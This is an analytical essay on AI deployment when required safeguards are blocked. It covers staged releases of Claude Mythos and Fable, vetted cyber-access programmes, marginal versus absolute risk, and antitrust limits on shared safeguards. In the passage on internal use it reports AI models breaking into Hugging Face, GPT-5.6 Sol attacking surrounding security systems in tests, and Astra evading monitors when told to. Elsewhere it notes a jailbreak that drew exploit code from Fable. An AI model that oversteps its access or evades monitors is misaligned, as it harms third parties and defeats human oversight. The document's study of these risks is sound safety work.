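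Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that the models had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version OpenAI had published in August scored 6.72. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The comparison was a real test of the model's danger, but it did not measure the strength of any safeguard.

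But OpenAI was publishing weights at every step, so it could cancel later releases but could not recall weights that were already out. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own replication of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding the original protected people much less.

### Claude Mythos Preview

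Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it lacked safeguards good enough for a public release. The model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered it to organisations that build or defend important software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release other models of its class once it had new safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

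The partners faced fewer restrictions than the public would have. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, explains that filters monitored the partners' traffic for misuse but did not block it. Anthropic could therefore learn how defenders used the model and how often a filter would have interrupted them. It could learn little about whether the filter would stop an attacker, because the filter blocked nothing and few partners were likely to be attackers.

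In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". The computing power objection was about who should get a scarce service and had no bearing on whether wider access was safe.

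On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks, but didn't explain how it had met the objection. The new partners were in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

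By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the restricted release gave defenders a head start, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws found with the model.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for a few

A week later, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that send risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. The partners and the biologists would each get only the dangerous ability that their work required.

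Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "distillation", in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. They are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic admitted that it had made them too broad to release the model sooner, and it temporarily sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The developer in the running example could also send chemistry questions to a weaker model.

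The evidence for releasing Fable came mainly from attacks on its safeguards. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. An external partner made single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent entirely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. That depends on monitoring, which is the reason for the 30 days of logs.

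On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The company must have had most of its test results by 2 June, and may have drafted the earlier announcement cautiously. In April, it had set the condition that the safeguards be strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, but it gave no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell what changed in that week.

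### A release in reverse

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos 5 three days after launching them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that forbade access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. If identity checks had already been in place, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

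The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that one narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

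Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, after customers had been without it for 19 days.

Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand on what finding would justify a recall. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, or was easy to find. If governments accepted such a scale, a developer could announce in advance the score at which it would withdraw a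 model. So far, Anthropic has promised only to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Since October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
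- Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and they need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test.
- Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. The US government helps to review every application.

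Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Members may use the model only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

OpenAI gave large numbers of people access sooner. It introduced identity checks for security work in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses fewer requests and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI offered it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

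In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier with access to its specialised hacking models. SiliconANGLE reports that approved users still can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live production systems. OpenAI gives Blue members reduced refusals on several models, but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations first and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users complained, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. A few days is long enough to discover that a safeguard constantly blocks legitimate work, but far too short to measure rare misuse. OpenAI's safety overview for the launch did not name any finding from the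 first group that would have delayed the wider release, so the limited release looks more like a short delay than a test.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat logs differently. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to accept data retention, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows eligible members who already have zero data retention to keep it until customer-held logs are available. In effect, Anthropic temporarily accepts vetting in place of logs on its most dangerous model. OpenAI warned in April that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention.

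OpenAI's approach seems safer because a developer that relaxes refusals and filters depends more on monitoring. Suppose the developer in the running example switched off both for vetted users. Monitoring misses a quarter of the attempts that reach it, so the developer could tolerate 32 attempts a year with logs but only 8 without them. Real programmes keep some filters on, so the difference is smaller.

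### Who gets left out

Restricted access went first to mostly large organisations. One argument for this is safety, since a flaw in Apple's software endangers far more people than one in a small firm's. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools for cyberdefence, and the roughly 200 it had admitted by June were at most 0.2% of them. Small organisations also have fewer security staff to rely on instead.

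OpenAI made a similar criticism in April, when it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software can increasingly apply. Yet OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a large security company can show more easily than a volunteer who maintains one program.

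Anthropic's rules now allow some smaller applicants to qualify. A little-known testing firm can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can provide a recent report or client reference. Individuals can get Mythos through Defense Access. Anthropic has also put $35 million in credits into a fund for securing open-source software. Still, an independent researcher had to wait six months longer than Microsoft.

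A foreign organisation, such as a European power company, could also need the US government's consent, even if it met all of Anthropic's security requirements. After the June order, US organisations regained Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government.

### Leaks and stolen access

The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. How they did it remains unclear.

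The chance of such a failure rises with the number of partners. If each partner has a 1% chance per year of losing its credentials to a thief, and these thefts are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The usual reply is that stolen access is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut it off. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to make credentials harder to steal and less useful once stolen. Anthropic requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys, even for Defense Access. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key.

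These measures are sensible, but someone who steals a seven-day key can do a lot of damage in a week. The developer has to notice the theft before it can cut off access, which requires either its own logs or a customer who reports what the customer's logs show. The same applies to distillation. Vetting partners makes theft and distillation less likely but doesn't help the developer detect them.

### Risks of internal use

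Using a model only internally, the narrowest release, can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal work. One model that played a key role had never been released, and OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in for a week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Its own researchers were using the models with weaker safeguards. Before the break-in, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

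For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, so staff don't automatically get access to a newly trained model. OpenAI also encrypts stored versions of the model. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched for attempts to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. With the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to.

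Internal use still has an advantage for a developer with a blocked safeguard, because no customer can refuse logging, isolation or a pause. That helps only if the company uses these measures, so a developer that limits a model to internal use after losing a safeguard should review its internal protections before treating the problem as solved.

### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, only the safeguards inside the model remain, and users can try to remove those by retraining it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, retraining on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo trained refusals. The developer therefore has to assess before release what a skilled attacker could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

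Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested the worst case by making the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. For biology, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges using software tools. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's High threshold in either area. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do.

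This is a much better basis for publishing weights than a test of refusals, because it measures the model as an attacker would use it. But the result can become outdated, because the researchers used the training methods and tools of 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can combine it with later ones. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs a wider margin for error than one that can withdraw its model.

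Other researchers have looked for safeguards that survive retraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Removing a model's refusals would not be enough to obtain this knowledge, because the model had never learned it. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times longer than models with protections added after training. Their general abilities did not suffer.

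The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get round the protection. It is also unclear how well the method would work on much larger models, which may be able to infer the missing facts from ordinary science. For the chemistry-capable model, removing the relevant data would probably lower the risk from novices who don't know what to look for, but it would do less to stop a trained chemist with access to a library. The developer would also have no later stage in which to find out that it had misjudged either risk.

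## Should a developer deploy anyway if rivals will?

A developer that can't use a required safeguard, and can't narrow the release enough to do without it, may still argue that it should deploy because other companies will serve the same users anyway. Sometimes one company's refusal would indeed achieve little. But that isn't evidence that the deployment is safe, and the argument depends on guesses about rivals that a developer can seldom check.

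### The argument from rivals

The argument for deploying anyway is that if the developer withholds its model, users will go to a rival whose model is no better protected, so withholding prevents little harm. The argument also assumes that the careful developer will fall behind and lose its influence over the industry, along with the money and models it needs for safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's February 2026 policy, gives the fullest defence of deploying anyway in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it is a mistake to get responsible companies to slow down when others won't. He also doubts that a lone pause would serve as a warning, because of what he calls a "grey zone" in the evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping with weapons.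 More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped work at such a point would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He also thinks pausing alone could be the best option in some future situation, but he objects to promising in advance to do so.

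### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a deployment causes. Marginal risk is what the deployment adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose that a model sold without a required safeguard would cause 4 serious incidents a year. If the developer withholds it, some of the users give up, and the rest move to an equally unguarded rival and cause 3 incidents there. The marginal risk is then:

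4 − 3 = 1

If fewer users move and they cause only 1.5 incidents, the marginal risk is 2.5. The absolute risk is 4 in both cases.

Marginal risk is worth measuring. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that it is generally easier to estimate than absolute risk, and that a developer can use it to compare its model with, for example, a world in which people have no AI model. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found at least six companies whose policies referred to that baseline explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down because its September 2025 framework formally allows marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment.

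Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This keeps standards high because the baseline is good practice, whereas comparing oneself with the least careful rival lowers them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

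In the running example, whether the deployment is acceptable can depend on whether the developer measures absolute or marginal risk. Without logs, 20 attempts a year succeed, and the developer tolerates 8, so the deployment fails on absolute risk. It passes on marginal risk if at least 12 of the 20, or 60%, would have succeeded with a rival's model instead, so that verdict depends on a guess about where criminals would otherwise have gone. The developer set its tolerance as a limit on harm from its product. Counting only the marginal part raises that limit, and the developer should disclose this if it makes the change.

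### Would the users really move?

Ordinary customers can often switch to a rival, as when a bank that objects to Anthropic's logs turns to OpenAI. But most of the risk comes from a small number of dangerous users, who may behave differently. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse to stay the same when a second company lowers its protections. Dangerous users must know about the first company's unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

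Each condition can fail. An attacker may pick the most famous model instead of the least guarded one. Moving from an online service to an open-weight model can take hardware and skill that a novice lacks. Two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker than either alone, so a second unguarded model may add danger even when the first is already on sale.

For accidents caused by the models themselves, marginal risk is nearly as large as absolute risk, because a rival's deployment barely reduces the risk a developer adds with its own. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is just as careless, the monthly chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is about 2%, and the first can still halve it by closing. Williams and colleagues make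 the same point about an AI system escaping its developer's control, and add that several escaped systems could worsen the harm from one another.

Rivals also need time to catch up. If the nearest one is six months behind, a developer that withholds its model for a year prevents incidents at a rate of 4 a year for the first half and 1 a year for the second:

4 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2.5

The argument from rivals is therefore weakest for the company in the lead. Anthropic's earlier exception applied only if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach such thresholds first, even when the added risk is not small.

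The argument is strongest when the rival's model is less protected. If the users who moved would cause 6 incidents with that model, the marginal risk of deploying is −2, and withholding does harm. A developer in that position has a serious case, but according to Williams and colleagues, it would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, so its judgement of a rival's model would be even less certain. Some safeguards are also hard to see from outside. The developer in the running example could test a rival's refusals and filter by attacking them, but it would struggle to find out whether the rival searches its logs.

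### When every developer reasons alike

Suppose four developers each sell an unguarded model that causes 4 incidents a year, for a total of 16. Each developer calculates that its marginal risk is 1, meaning there would be 1 fewer incident a year if it alone held back. The four assessments add up to 4 incidents and omit the other 12, even though none of the 16 would happen if all four developers held back.

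Suppose the developers withdraw one at a time, and three quarters of each departing developer's incidents move to the remaining developers, split equally among them.

| Developers still selling | Incidents a year | Prevented by the latest withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | |
| 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 12.03 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 12.03 |

The first three withdrawals together prevent about 4 incidents, and the last prevents 12. Anthropic's position in mid-2026 was broadly consistent with this. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic judged in a report that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause by several. The limited effect of acting alone is a good reason to seek an agreement (the subject of the next section), but it gives each of the four developers little reason to describe its product as low-risk.

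A developer's marginal risk can be smallest when the situation is most dangerous. *Marginal risk is BS* suggested at first that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's share might be a third to a tenth of the total risk. A commenter replied with a deliberately grim example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first system built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, and the post's author accepted the point. But the example does little to support marginal risk as a standard for deployment, since all three developers could pass a test that allowed each to add three percentage points.

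Small increases in risk can also accumulate. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between judging a model against a fixed historical standard and judging it by the risk it adds. Under the second approach, each release can become part of the baseline for the next. If ten companies each raise the current level of risk by 1% every month, it rises by about 10% in a month and more than triples in a year, even though no single release would look alarming. A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023, would at least show the total increase.

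How likely rivals are to hold back depends partly on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as each preferring joint restraint but fearing being the only one to hold back. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. His view partly fits the Axios account, since each player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when the other holds back. The two views differ over whether the other companies would accept joint restraint if somebody offered it.

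In September 2026, seven months after Karnofsky's defence, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk endorsed the call. Endorsements are easy to give, and none of these was a promise to withhold a product. Still, a developer that justifies deployment by saying that rivals will never hold back now has to explain why it hasn't asked them to.

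### Does waiting cost a developer its influence?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how a careful company might influence its rivals. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

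The record partly supports him. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months. Meta took 17 months, which *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites in arguing that competition over safety also needs a legal minimum.

But rivals can copy bad practices as easily as good ones. If a leading developer sells a model without a safeguard it has publicly called necessary, it gives its rivals an excuse to do the same. So the more influence a company has, the more harm this kind of deployment can do.

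The premise also concerns a bigger sacrifice than most blocked safeguards would require. Karnofsky was mainly concerned with protecting models against the best-resourced governments. He thought Anthropic could achieve this in the time available only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. A developer that can't keep logs for some of its customers loses those sales, but it can still train models, sell to everyone else and do safety research with the model it has withheld. Musk made a similar distinction in reply to Amodei, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

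Some delays have not permanently hurt a developer's competitive position. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. By April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. That is one case from a slower period, and a company with less money might not have recovered. It is too early to tell how much Anthropic's current delay in pretraining its next models will set it back, but the company evidently didn't think the wait would make it irrelevant.

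Another problem with the premise is that every developer can use it. Each company tends to think it is more careful than its competitors, so each can conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Mowshowitz fears that pointing to worse rivals will become "a basically universal excuse", and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

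### The case for a firm rule

A firm rule would be the deployment rule, applied to absolute risk, with no exception for rivals.

One advantage is that customers and governments would have a reason to give way. Suppose that accepting logs would cost a bank $1 million a year, and that the developer's model is worth $5 million a year more to the bank than the next best one. If the bank refuses the logs, it loses $5 million if the developer holds firm and nothing if the developer gives in. The bank should therefore accept the logs as long as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the developer will hold firm. A developer with a record of giving in will find it hard to persuade the bank even of that. (Firmness has limits, too. If a rival sells a similar model without logs, so that the developer's is worth only $500,000 more, the bank will refuse even when it is certain to lose access.)

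Refusing to deploy can also draw attention to the obstacle. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment won't get the same reaction. Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf is a fair reply when the danger is in dispute, but it has less force when somebody has forbidden a safeguard that works. The developer can then show legislators a specific test or log, the clause that rules it out, and the product it is holding back as a result, without having to convince them that a catastrophe is near. This may still fail, as it did when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

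The rule would also guard against bias in developers' own estimates. In the running example, nobody has measured what share of the successful attempts would have succeeded elsewhere, and a company with a sale at stake will probably find reasons to put it at 60% or higher. GovAI saw the same danger in Anthropic's old exception, which gave the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

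Karnofsky makes the good counterpoint that a firm rule also distorts an estimate, that of the model's capabilities, because a company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong motive to find that it hasn't. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind at Anthropic, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The pressure on capability tests seems the lesser problem, since outside evaluators can repeat those tests if the developer gives them access, while no one can check where users would have gone if the developer hadn't deployed.

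Finally, a court may not accept the argument that rivals would have deployed anyway. Williams and colleagues compare it with the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have developed the cancer anyway, yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable. A developer that adopts a safeguard and later drops it may be in an especially weak position, because it can't claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

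### What a firm rule costs

A firm rule can hurt legitimate users as well as the developer. If Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview entirely to itself, its partners could not have used it to find flaws in their software. A developer can avoid that loss by applying the rule to each deployment separately, as Anthropic in effect did. In other cases, the people who would benefit go without because no safe version exists for them.

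A hospital that can't get a well-tested model without logs may install something worse, such as an open-weight model with no filter. The marginal-risk calculation can show that a strict rule would increase the number of incidents. The rule's defenders have to accept that this will sometimes happen, and argue that developers would claim it much more often than it was true.

The drawback that most affected Anthropic is that companies break promises that are too hard to keep. GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when it lacked adequate safeguards, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when it would otherwise have had to pause. The third option, which Anthropic chose and GovAI prefers, was to drop the promise and explain why.

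Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change early than to break the promise when it mattered. But he argues that Anthropic is still accountable for the change, because people had relied on what its staff told them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, supports the new policy but concedes that he and colleagues had made the old one sound more ironclad than it was, and that this showed poor judgement. Such a promise can do harm before anyone breaks it, because people may take jobs or put off regulation in reliance on it.

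This shows that a company shouldn't announce a rule it doesn't expect to follow, not that the rule is wrong. A more honest policy would keep the rule and publish a narrow exception. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky helped to develop and still quotes, had one. A developer could continue if it believed that the risks from others were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down that language because the evidence may never justify such alarm. That is a reasonable objection to declaring an emergency, but a company can still say that a deployment exceeds the limit it set for itself.

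### The options in order of preference

A developer should try the alternatives before using its rivals' conduct as a reason to deploy. The list below starts with the options that let it serve at least some users while keeping the absolute risk within tolerance.

1. Substitute another safeguard. The developer should test whether the risk stays within the original tolerance, using people who don't gain from the sale. In the running example, whatever replaces the logs may miss up to 40% of the attempts that reach it.
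2. Remove the dangerous capability, by changing the training data or by sending risky questions to a weaker model. The test is whether skilled attackers can get the capability back with the access that users will have. For an open-weight model, that includes retraining it.
3. Narrow the use. The developer needs evidence that the remaining users will make few enough serious attempts, which means no more than 400 a year for the chemistry-capable model without logs. It must also be able to cut off anyone who breaks the terms.
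4. Seek permission. This is worthwhile if the developer can name the person or body able to lift the block, make a specific request, and say when it expects an answer. An application doesn't reduce the risk, so the affected deployment stays closed in the meantime.
5. Wait. The developer should be able to say what it is waiting for, such as a new law, a better filter or repairs to vulnerable software, and when it will look at the decision again. If it can't, it is cancelling the deployment and should tell customers so.
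6. Deploy and disclose the gap. The developer has to show that withholding would prevent very little harm, even on assumptions that are unfavourable to its case.

The developer can seek permission while it pursues any of the other options. Deploying with a disclosed gap comes last because it breaks the deployment rule. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice can't use that option.

Where the law allows deploying anyway, developers should prepare for that option long before they need it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* advises companies to plan for the possibility that they will go ahead with inadequate protection, and to be open about it with those affected. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a start, since they must address the gaps between the company's actual safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Karnofsky adds that if Anthropic goes ahead with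 a high-risk system, it must also discuss how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules already require companies to explain why they are proceeding.

A good disclosure would also name the missing safeguard and whoever blocked it, list the alternatives the developer tried, and give a date on which the deployment ends unless the board renews it. It would report both measures of risk, with the range of estimates behind them, and an outside evaluator should check the claim about rivals. In the example of the four incidents, suppose the developer decided in advance to accept a marginal risk of up to 2. It passes if the users who move would cause 3 incidents elsewhere, which makes the marginal risk 1, and fails if they would cause 1.5, which makes it 2.5. If the developer can't tell which estimate is right,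 it should keep the model off the market. If it establishes that the marginal risk is 1 and deploys, it should publish the 4 as well, because its users and their victims are exposed to all four incidents.

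## Can developers agree to require the same safeguards?

A developer that would lose customers by requiring a safeguard might keep them if its rivals required the same safeguard. Developers can usually share information about attacks and adopt common technical standards, but competition law in the United States and the EU may prohibit them from agreeing to hold a product back. A law that imposed the same safeguard on every developer would mostly avoid this legal problem, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

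### Why a shared requirement costs less

Suppose two developers sell similar models, either of which is worth $3 million a year more to a bank than the open-weight model it could run itself. Accepting logs would cost the bank $1 million a year. If only one developer requires logs, the bank buys from the other and keeps the $3 million. If both require them, the bank's best option is to accept the logs and keep $2 million, so neither developer loses the sale. This stops working if the logs cost the bank more than $3 million a year, because the bank would then run the open-weight model, and no developer would be monitoring its use.

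The shared requirement works by preventing the bank from buying a comparable model without logs. This also makes such an agreement legally suspect, because protecting buyers' options is one of the main purposes of competition law.

### What competitors may share and standardise

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under a "rule of reason", but treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that produce benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and don't eliminate it.

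Technical information about attacks is the safest thing to share. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the statement covered details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans. A developer could therefore probably tell its rivals how a new jailbreak works, but would take a bigger risk by telling them which customers had refused logging. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites Agri Stats, a data service that allegedly helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output by circulating sensitive information among them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make a similar distinction, and warn that a company can break the law just by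 receiving a rival's future plans without objecting.

Companies may not share security information even when the law permits it. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security.

Common technical standards are also usually lawful, although companies can abuse them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to this conduct.

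The Commission's guidelines treat a standard as generally legally safe if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is fair, and nobody has to comply. The last condition makes it harder to require safeguards, because a developer can ignore a voluntary standard for keeping logs and still sell to the bank. If every developer promises to follow the standard, it needs a stronger legal justification.

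Developers also have to avoid agreeing on a maximum level of protection. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on exceeding that requirement. An agreement that every filter must catch at least 90% of attacks would be much easier to defend than an agreement not to aim for 95%.

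### Promises to withhold a system

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit themselves. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal agreement to pause could count as a limit on output and be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause credible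 would also be the evidence of an agreement.

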